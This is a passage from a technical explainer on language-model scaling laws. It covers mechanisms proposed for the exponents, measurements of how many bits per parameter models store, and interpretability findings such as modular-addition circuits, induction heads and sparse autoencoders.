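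On a smaller graph, with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, the exponents were 0.67 in parameters and 0.68 in data. On a graph where the number of neighbours does follow a power law, the results were similar, though the power law in model size fitted somewhat worse. So a power law in the data was not necessary to produce one in the loss, and it did not clearly help. The exact exponents are less certain because they depended on which points the team included in the fit, and the random-graph results needed a careful search for good training settings. Barkeshli and colleagues also do not rule out that power laws develop in the network's activations and cause the one in the loss.

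### From word pairs to web text

A random walk differs greatly from English, so Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on simplified versions of web text. The simplest version preserves only how often one token follows another. The next two were generated by transformers trained on web text, one with a single layer and the other with two. A dataset with more structure is more predictable, so it has lower entropy per token, which they estimated from the floors of their fitted curves.

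| Training text | Entropy (nats) | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs only | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

All four rows use µP and a context of 50 tokens. The exponent in parameters nearly halves once the text contains more than token pairs, then changes little. Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as falling steadily with complexity, but the last drop depends on using their web-text runs without µP, where α_N was 0.35. The exponent in data changes less, and they consider it fairly stable at around 0.5. Within each row, the fitted exponents typically varied by 0.05 to 0.1.

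These experiments show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none, but they don't explain why. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT have proposed three mechanisms, one each for width, training time and depth.

### Width and overlapping features

The explanation for width is superposition. Suppose a layer has m dimensions and represents each feature as a direction of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of each direction along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. A random second direction is equally likely to point any way, so the squared overlap between two random directions also averages 1/m.

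Arranging the directions carefully helps only a little. For ν directions, the average squared overlap can't be lower than

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the mean squared overlap between feature directions is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for random directions. For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it is 0.00098, compared with 0.001. An active feature causes a false reading in another feature equal to their overlap, so interference adds a squared error of about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, or width. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss from interference.

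Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) tested this on a toy network that compresses 10,240 features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recovers them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With strong decay, the network represented only the most frequent features and dropped the rest. The loss was the total contribution of the dropped features, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When they reversed the decay, so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features with some overlap. The loss then fell approximately as 1/m for all three frequency distributions they tried, only one of which was a power law.

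The rule fails when a few features are much more common than the rest. If the frequency of the kth feature falls faster than about k^−1.5, the exponent rises above 1 and depends on the data again. Liu and colleagues found this boundary by experiment but can't derive it. Token frequencies in real text fall roughly as 1/k, well inside the range where the exponent stays near 1.

They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The squared overlaps between the tokens' directions in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the loss fell as a power law in m with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

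Neither measurement is strong evidence that superposition determines the loss. Random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/m, whatever their effect on the predictions. The wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so 0.91 isn't the effect of width alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and expect the losses from width and depth to be of similar size because engineers choose roughly balanced model shapes.

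### Training time and peaked predictions

Softmax gives the largest score the highest probability, but that probability is close to 1 only if the largest score is far above the others. Let β be the overall scale of the scores, and let g be the gap between the top two scores divided by β. If the highest-scoring answer is always right, the loss on one input is approximately ln(1 + e^(−βg)).

With β = 10, an input with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.00005 nats, while one with a gap of 0.1 has a loss of 0.31. Raising β to 100 almost eliminates the loss on the second input, but an input with a gap of 0.01 now has a loss of 0.31. The remaining loss always comes from near-ties, where g is smaller than about 1/β. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, and so is the average loss:

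L ≈ c/β

The slope of this curve is −c/β², so gradient descent increases β more and more slowly:

dβ/dτ = c/β², which gives β³ ≈ 3cτ

τ is the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, in units that absorb any constant factor. So β grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3), which means that halving the loss takes eight times as much training time. The derivation needs a supply of near-ties, but no power law in the data. When a model sees each token once and the learning rate follows the same kind of schedule, τ is proportional to D, so α_D would also be 1/3.

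*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent slightly differently and tests it on a one-layer network that learns to imitate another. The loss fell almost exponentially when the target probabilities were nearly flat, and as τ^(−1/3) when they were sharply peaked. The power law ends once β gets close to the target network's own scale. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) analyses the one-layer case more rigorously, including the noise from random batches, but doesn't test the analysis on language models.

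Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of Pythia models at different points in training and found exponents very close to 1/3. They also needed to show that next-token predictions are peaked enough for the mechanism to apply, so they took the floor of 1.69 nats from the Chinchilla formula as the highest possible average entropy of the next token. Normally distributed scores would need a β of at least 6.87 to produce an entropy that low, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the power law should begin.

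If β can grow only from 4.55 to 6.87, a factor of 1.5, then the training time can grow only by a factor of about 3.4 before the power law has to end. The calculation is rough, since real scores aren't normally distributed and 6.87 is a lower limit. But a similar problem appeared in the Pythia measurements, where the scale of the output scores grew with an exponent near 1/3 at first and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suggested that the weights were by then changing direction instead of growing, which their derivation doesn't cover.

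*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026) offered a better answer. A transformer also uses softmax inside each attention head (a component that sets how much each earlier position contributes). A head that has to pick out one word among hundreds needs a very peaked distribution. In a toy model with one softmax in the middle and another at the output, Liu and colleagues found that the loss falls as τ^(−1/3) if either softmax has to become sharply peaked. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the 1/β law holds for any reasonable measure of error, and so for a softmax deep inside a network.

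In Pythia-12B, many attention heads in the later layers were more sharply peaked than the output. Late in training, the scores in some of them were still growing with an exponent near 1/3. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model to match a trained model's raw output scores by minimising the squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output scale soon levelled off, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing at about the predicted rate, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent of about 1/3.

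This rules out the output softmax as the only bottleneck. It makes attention a plausible bottleneck, but doesn't prove that the attention heads cause the power law, because something else could slow the whole network while the attention scores happen to grow. A more direct test would be to set the scale of the scores by hand and check whether the loss falls faster.

### Depth and averaging

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways extra layers could help. The layers could build increasingly abstract concepts, take small steps along a smooth path, or all make similar, imperfect corrections whose errors partly cancel.

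The cancellation is easy to calculate. Suppose the output is the average of ℓ layers' predictions. Let A be the average squared error of a single layer, and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the output is then exactly

C + (A − C)/ℓ

C is the error that all the layers share, and averaging can't remove it. With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the error is 0.4 with 4 layers, 0.3 with 8 and 0.25 with 16. If A and C don't change with the depth ℓ, the error above C is proportional to 1/ℓ.

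To find out which of the three happens in practice, Liu and colleagues measured how much each layer of Pythia-410M changes the direction of the activations. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all changed the direction by similar, fairly small amounts. Only a few tokens stopped changing early, mostly the first tokens of documents, whereas we would expect simple tokens in general to do so if layers built up abstractions. Across models, the average change in direction was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, ℓ. Successive updates were only weakly related, which doesn't fit a smooth path. In toy networks, loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ³ for a smooth path after enough training, and as 1/ℓ for averaging.

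They also fitted about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla losses with separate terms for width, depth and data. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth exponent is compatible with 1, but its error is too large to exclude many other values.

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares softmax attention with linear attention, which omits the softmax. Each model receives labelled points and must predict the label of a new one. When the task was to copy the label of a matching point, the linear model improved with depth at a rate that depended on the spectrum of the data, because it learned strong components before weak ones. The softmax model solved this task with one layer. When the task was to average the labels of the two closest points, the linear model stopped improving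 after a layer or two. The softmax model's reducible loss fell approximately in inverse proportion to depth for every spectrum tested, and it learned strong and weak components at about the same rate.

Part of this result follows from the design, since every layer in the main softmax model reads the same fixed input and the output is an average over layers. Peng and colleagues report similar signs in versions closer to a standard transformer. The design doesn't guarantee that A and C settle to constants as the depth grows, but they did in the experiments.

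### One third, one third and one sixth

*Neural Scaling Universality*, by Liu and Gore, combines the three mechanisms:

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Only the three coefficients depend on the data and the architecture. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. Making it 1% wider at fixed N requires removing about 2% of its layers, so the width term falls by about 1% and the depth term grows by about 2%. At the shape that minimizes loss, these changes cancel, so the width term is twice the depth term. This fixes the ratio of width to depth, so N grows as the cube of the width. 1/m is therefore proportional to N^(−1/3), and α_N is 1/3.

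The exponents for parameters and data are equal, so both should grow by the same factor as compute increases. The reducible loss then falls as C^(−1/6), where C now stands for compute. Ten times the compute cuts this loss by about 32%, and halving it takes 64 times the compute. At this optimum, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

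Liu and Gore compared the formula with three families of models:

- For Pythia, fitting the training curves of four models with a free exponent gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence on width and depth is much weaker, because they fitted three constants to only six models after leaving out the two smallest.
- For Chinchilla, the formula fits well once they exclude the runs with the least data. The best ratio of width to depth comes out at about 64, close to the shapes the engineers used. Ratios from about 20 to 180 add less than 5% to the reducible loss, which would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly matters.
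- For Farseer, width and depth always grow in proportion, so the good fit with both exponents at 1/3 supports the predicted α_N but can't separate the width and depth terms.

In both Chinchilla and Farseer, the lowest loss at each level of compute also fell approximately as C^(−1/6).

A formula whose exponents come from theory is less likely to fit by accident, so this is better evidence than another fit with free constants. But the free fit to the Chinchilla data gave an α_D of 0.30 ± 0.01, which is three standard errors below 1/3. Liu and Gore reply that the exponent of 1/3 applies to training time, τ. If engineers use larger batches or lower learning rates for longer runs, D grows slightly faster than τ, and α_D falls slightly below 1/3.

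### Does the exponent change with the data?

Liu and Gore point out that 1/3 lies between the original Chinchilla estimate of 0.28 and the replication's 0.37. This is weak evidence for 1/3, since both estimates come from the same set of training runs, as does the 0.30. Those runs also used a single mixture of text, so even a perfect measurement of 1/3 wouldn't show that other text has the same exponent. A theory in which α_D depends on the data could give 1/3 for that mixture and a different value for another.

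A useful test changes only the text. Cagnetta and colleagues ran such a test with children's stories and encyclopedia articles. Their formula γ/(2β), where β is a property of the text and not the softmax scale, predicted 0.185 and 0.141, close to the slopes they observed. Liu and colleagues object in the attention paper that this analysis ignores the irreducible loss. The criticism is fair, but that omission doesn't explain why the learning curves for different context lengths have the same shape after rescaling with a separately measured β, and the softmax mechanism makes no prediction about context length.

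*Neural Scaling Universality* also suggests a compromise. Early in training, a model's predictions are fairly flat, so softmax behaves almost linearly and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent becomes 1/3. If so, the slope should get steeper as the data grow, but on the children's stories it got shallower. This isn't decisive either, because leaving out the floor also makes a curve look shallower at the end.

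The two sides may also be measuring different things. Cagnetta and colleagues made many passes through each dataset, so the amount of data was the bottleneck. The softmax mechanism concerns the number of training steps, which can't be separated from the amount of data in single-pass training because every step uses new data. Liu and Gore conclude that language models are limited more by steps than by text, and that reusing data might lower the loss further. We could test this by training for more passes on the same text and comparing the loss with that from an equal number of steps on new text. If the losses match, the number of steps was the bottleneck. Both theories could then be right, with an exponent of 1/3 for a single pass and γ/(2β) in the limit of many passes.

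The random-walk results are a problem for both sides. In their paper on peaked distributions, Liu and colleagues cite them as further evidence that scaling laws don't need a power law in the data, but add that such work can't explain why the exponent for training time is so small in language models. Yet an α_D of 0.75 is also far from 1/3. One possible defence is that the derivation needs near-ties of every size, which this graph may lack because every next node is either one of a few equally likely neighbours or impossible.

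The α_N of 1.03 conflicts less with the predicted 1/3 than it seems to, because the prediction assumes that depth grows with width, and these transformers always had two layers. Their parameter count is proportional to the width m when the embedding table dominates, and to m² when the layers do. A loss proportional to 1/m would therefore give an α_N between 1/2 and 1.

The results from the simplified languages are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The models had the same vocabulary and the same two layers for every text, so a loss that scales as 1/m should give about the same α_N each time. Instead, α_N fell from 0.98 to 0.50. In one case, the web-text runs without µP, the data exponent α_D was also too high. It was 0.51, and Liu and Gore's allowance for batch size and learning rate can only explain values below 1/3. They could reply that two-layer models are too small for the formula,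 which they expect to hold only for large, well-trained ones. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, and its supporters now need to show that α_N stays the same when large models train on very different texts.

Peng and colleagues' best argument is probably their comparison of linear and softmax attention. Most theories with data-dependent exponents solve linear models, and in their experiments the spectrum of the data affected the depth exponent of the linear model but not of the softmax model. A similar experiment on real text could train the same transformer with and without softmax attention on several datasets. If softmax fixes the exponent, α_D should vary between datasets only in the linear version.

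## How many bits does a model store?

A falling loss means that training has put information about the text into the parameters, whether the scaling exponents come from the text or from softmax. Researchers measure how much by comparing predictions made with and without the trained model. A token's loss, in bits, is the number of bits an ideal code needs to encode the token. If a token takes 11 bits without the trained model and 1 bit with it, the model supplies the other 10.

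With ordinary text, it's hard to tell whether those 10 bits come from memorizing the passage or from general knowledge of English. Researchers therefore measure storage capacity with artificial data, whose information content they can calculate exactly.

### Facts about invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The attributes other than the name have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so specifying one takes 47.6 bits. The names come from a pool of 160 million, which adds about 7.3 bits per person in a dataset of a million people. Such a dataset contains about 55 million bits of knowledge, however many sentences express it.

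Allen-Zhu and Li turned these facts into English biographies, trained GPT-2-style models on them, and measured the loss only on the words that state a fact. There are 200 birth cities, so specifying one takes 7.6 bits if the model has learned nothing about the person. If the model gives the right city a probability of 50%, specifying it still takes one bit, so the model has stored 6.6 bits. They also proved that, averaged over random datasets, the weights must contain at least about as many bits as this method counts.

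When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and even for models with only attention layers. With 100 exposures to each fact, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference to capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

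Web text is less favourable because it mixes useful facts with a lot of other material. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, compared with only 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage, much like a website's name above its articles, reduced the loss for facts seen 100 times to a factor of 2.

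Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They did not measure how much knowledge those 20.5 billion words contain, but believe it is less than 14 billion bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

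### Random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, no sequence helps to predict another. They measured how much a model stored by taking the number of bits in the dataset and subtracting the number needed to encode it with the trained model's predictions.

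The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off, and the researchers took the highest value as each model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, memorised about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 sequences. The models averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights. People usually quote a figure of 3.6.

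Neither team trained its models on the other's data, so we can't say exactly why one got 2 bits per parameter and the other 3.6. One likely reason is that Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, although their models also have to learn English and connect each fact to a name. The stored facts are more useful, though, because a model can learn to answer questions about them after some fine-tuning, whereas it can only repeat a memorised random string.

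Repetition probably matters too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so each sequence in a dataset of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times. Sequences in their two largest datasets appeared only about 500 and 250 times, and the model they examined memorised less of those datasets. However, Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more than 1,000 exposures would have raised their own figure much.

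Most of the 2026 results are lower:

- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels and found 0.78 or 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on whether the fitted line had to pass through zero.
- *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for 100-bit sequences, in models with one layer and with twelve. Models that had already memorised some sequences also memorised new ones more efficiently.
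- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The best result was 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, a lower limit because training was short.

The adapter experiments also show how a capacity measurement can mislead. In one case, training reduced the number of bits needed to encode unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840, so the adapter had clearly learned something about random tokens in general. But its measured capacity was zero because it didn't encode any training sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the number needed with random guessing.

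In most of these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter varies about sevenfold. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that the figures of 2 and 3.6 describe well-trained models at particular dataset sizes and don't predict how capacity changes with the amount of data. This matters for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which uses a range of 2 to 4 bits as a theoretical basis for estimating the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from the facts they can recall. An estimate based on that argument alone would be too low for a model that had seen each fact less often.

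### Eight billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens

The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it could store 3.6 gigabytes. If each token is stored as a 17-bit number, enough for a large vocabulary of 131,072 different tokens, the training data takes up about 32 terabytes, roughly 9,000 to 16,000 times the model's capacity.

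This exaggerates the difference, because text is predictable and compresses well. At 2.8 bits per token, which is about Chinchilla's predicted loss, the training text would still take more than 5 terabytes. Morris and colleagues put it at around 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token. Even the compressed text is over a thousand times larger than the model's capacity, so the model can't have memorised most of it. Its ability to predict the training text must come mostly from regularities that apply to many passages.

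### Memorising and generalising

To separate memorisation from generalisation, Morris and colleagues use a second model as a reference for what someone could predict from a general knowledge of text. If the trained model encodes a training passage in fewer bits than the reference does, they count the difference as unintended memorisation. They count information about the general process that produced the text as generalisation. For example, a model that can do the calculation might predict the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen them. The measured amount of memorisation depends on the reference, because a better reference encodes the passage in fewer bits and so leaves a smaller difference.

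They trained models on web text after removing duplicate passages. For a model of fixed size, memorisation first rose with the size of the dataset and then fell as the model began to generalise. The loss on new text also showed double descent, rising as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity and falling quickly once it exceeded that capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this shared information helps it predict new text. The explanation fits the timing of the improvement, but the loss alone can't show that this happens inside the model.

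They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models continued it exactly. With very small datasets, the models could complete every training passage. With large ones, they completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so a correct completion doesn't prove that a model memorised the passage. In real training sets, however, some passages occur many times, and the experiments with biographies suggest that repetition makes them much easier to store.

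### How a weight matrix can hold facts

These experiments measure capacity but don't explain how weights store a fact. Associative memories offer a simple explanation. According to *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), Cabannes and colleagues (2024) studied how such a memory's error rate depends on model size and the amount of data. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) build on that set-up and calculate how many facts fit.

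Suppose each question x has a random direction e_x in a space of d dimensions, and each answer y has a random direction u_y. All the directions have length 1. If f(x) is the right answer to x, we can store all the facts in one table of weights:

W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ

Each term is a d × d table, made by multiplying every component of the answer's direction by every component of the question's. To recall a fact, we multiply W by the question's direction:

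W e_x = u_f(x) + Σ (e_x′ · e_x) u_f(x′) (over all other questions x′)

The first part is the right answer, and the second is interference from all the other facts, as in superposition. The memory outputs the answer whose direction overlaps most with the result.

The right answer scores about 1. With F facts, the interference is the sum of about F small terms with random signs, each around 1/d in size, so a wrong answer typically scores about √F/d above or below zero. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, this typical size is 0.1, and the highest-scoring wrong answer reaches only about 0.4. With 100,000 facts, the typical size is 0.32, the highest-scoring wrong answer reaches about 1.4, and recall usually fails. If all the directions were perpendicular, there would be no interference, but only 1,000 facts would fit.

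Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of facts can therefore grow as d², the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues prove this for the case where every question has a different answer. If many questions share an answer, the capacity of a single table can fall to about d. They also prove that the capacity of networks with a hidden layer is nearly proportional to the number of weights.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) notes that the proof for a single table requires d² to be much larger than F(log F)⁴, which leaves the exact limit open. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives sharper limits. The simple sum works until F ln F reaches about d²/8, and the best possible table works until F ln F reaches d²/2. With 1,000 dimensions, the limits are about 13,000 and 46,000 facts. Each fact selects one of F answers and so carries log₂ F bits,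 which puts the limits at roughly 0.18 and 0.72 bits per weight. The second figure is similar to the lower measurements for transformers, though a transformer has many layers and can adjust its directions during training.

Nichani and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens and then give the answer. They proved that it can answer perfectly if it has roughly as many attention weights, or as many other weights, as there are facts. This agrees with the biography experiments, in which models with only attention layers still reached about 2 bits per parameter. They also tracked training in a simplified version and found a stage at which the model uses only the relation. If asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name a capital, but not necessarily Paris.

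### The area under the loss curve

Nobody knows in advance how much information ordinary text contains, so researchers need another way to estimate how much of it a model absorbs. One option is prequential coding, the sender-and-receiver method that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues applied to Pythia. It subtracts the text's code length under the finished model from its code length during training. On a graph, the difference is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at its final level. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this method in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to estimate how much learnable structure a dataset contains.

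The area is zero for random text, because the loss never falls, and small for text that repeats a simple pattern, because the loss drops at once. A large area requires a loss that keeps falling for a long time.

A scaling law lets us calculate the area. If the part of the loss that depends on data is B/D^α_D, the area after D tokens is

∫₀ᴰ (B/t^α_D − B/D^α_D) dt = [α_D/(1 − α_D)] × D × B/D^α_D

With the published Chinchilla constants, the data term at 1.4 trillion tokens is 0.163 nats and the factor in front is 0.39. The area is therefore about 0.063 nats per token, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits in total. Divided among Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, that is 1.8 bits each. The other two sets of constants give less:

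| Constants | α_D | Data term (nats) | Area (bits) | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.28 | 0.163 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 0.285 | 0.142 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 |
| Replication | 0.37 | 0.075 | 0.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 |

These figures are the author's rough arithmetic, not published measurements. The Chinchilla formula was fitted to separate training runs, but the area should come from the loss curve of a single run. Partway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is usually higher than in a shorter run that ends at that point. The true area could be larger as a result.

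The match between the 1.8 and the 2 bits per parameter from the biographies is a coincidence of Chinchilla's size and training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 88 bits per parameter with the published constants and 50 with the replication's. A 16-bit parameter can't store either amount. Either the formula fails for a small model with so much data, or the area includes a lot of information that the model doesn't keep.

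Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference between two upper limits isn't an upper limit. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, add that at every step the method counts the whole gap between the model's predictions and the truth, although the model closes only a little of it.

In their alternative, a student model generates possible training examples, a teacher model chooses among them, and the code records only the choices. Suppose the student gives each of two words a probability of 50%, and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%. Writing down a word would take about 1 bit, but recording the choices that shift the student's samples to the teacher's probabilities takes only about 0.03 bits per word on average, if many choices are encoded together. Anyone with the untrained student and the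 record of choices can repeat the training and recover the trained student exactly.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this code needs about 1 bit per parameter, and the number falls as the models get larger. A larger model also needs fewer bits in total than a smaller one to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that the information a model absorbs from text doesn't grow in proportion to its parameters, even if its capacity does. However, the code describes the student rather than the teacher, which learned from real text. It also counts information that the student learned early and later lost, so the finished model may contain less.

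A model that stores more bits isn't necessarily better. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the future of a row of cells that change according to a simple rule. With limited computing power, the models seemed to learn a growing collection of recurring patterns, and the estimated amount of information they stored rose. With more computing power, models that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the estimate suddenly dropped, probably because they had learned the short rule itself.

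How useful a stored bit is also depends on how often it applies. A 10-bit fact that comes up once in a billion tokens lowers the average loss by only a hundred-millionth of a bit per token, while a grammatical rule of the same size might help in every sentence. Many different mixtures of facts and rules could produce the same loss curve, so the area under the curve gives a rough estimate of the amount of information but doesn't show which facts and rules make it up.

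## What has been found inside trained models?

Researchers have to examine a model's weights and activations to learn which facts and rules it has stored. They have an almost complete account of some small networks that do one kind of arithmetic. For large language models, they have explanations of some individual predictions and long lists of features.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) provided the standard example of a mechanistic account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They reverse-engineered the small one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113 by combining angles. Its answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

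The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, as in counting days of the week. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle. Adding 5 and 4 means turning through 5/7 of the circle and then another 4/7. A turn of 9/7 ends at the same point as a turn of 2/7, so the answer is 2.

The network does this with sines and cosines. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2π/7, and combines two numbers with an identity from school trigonometry:

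cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. One such wave isn't very decisive, because the answers on either side of the right one still score 0.62. Adding waves that go round the circle two and three times as fast fixes this:

| Answer to 5 + 4 | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Total |
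|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With a modulus of 113, a single wave would be much worse, because at any frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with that sum, the loss on unseen additions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the sum leaves out was making the network slightly worse. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73). The account of individual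 neurons is a little less complete. A single frequency explained most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons, but less of the behaviour of the other 79.

Knowing the algorithm also let them track it during training. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its loss on unseen additions stayed high until about pass 9,400 and then fell suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and found that the circuit had grown gradually for thousands of passes before the drop. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers. A sudden fall in the loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit appeared suddenly.

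Understanding one network completely doesn't show how every network does the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that plain layered networks used far more frequencies than one-layer transformers, and that changing the training settings produced different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) partly explains, through a theoretical analysis, how the waves emerge from random starting weights in a two-layer network. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that a single circuit can solve.

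### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred, are probably the best-understood circuit in language models. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and, a page later, the model reads "Ada" again. Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict "Lovelace":

1. At each position, a previous-token head copies information about the token before it. The activations at "Lovelace" now also contain the information "the token before this one was Ada".
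2. At the second "Ada", the induction head compares the current token with that information at every earlier position. The comparison gives "Lovelace" a high score.
3. Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention, and the head copies the token from the position with the largest share. This raises the output score of "Lovelace".

With 100 earlier positions and scores of 0 everywhere except the match, a matching score of 5 would give "Lovelace" 60% of the attention, and a score of 10 would give it 99.6%. The circuit needs two layers because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

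This mechanism works even for random tokens, so it's a general rule and not a stored fact about Ada Lovelace. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that the heads form during a short period early in training, when the loss briefly falls faster and models become much better at using earlier text. In small attention-only models, interventions showed that the heads cause much of this improvement. For larger models, most of the evidence was correlational. Unlike the account of modular addition, this explanation covers only one of many circuits, and an induction head in a large model may also do other things.

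### Building a dictionary of features

Researchers can't look for every circuit in a language model by hand, so many of them start by extracting features automatically. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard version. It takes a list of activations x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

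x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The list z has many more entries than x, and each entry is the strength of one candidate feature. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the active features' strengths, so training favours using few features.

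The second term also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If x contains a single feature of strength 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and setting all but the k largest entries of z to zero.

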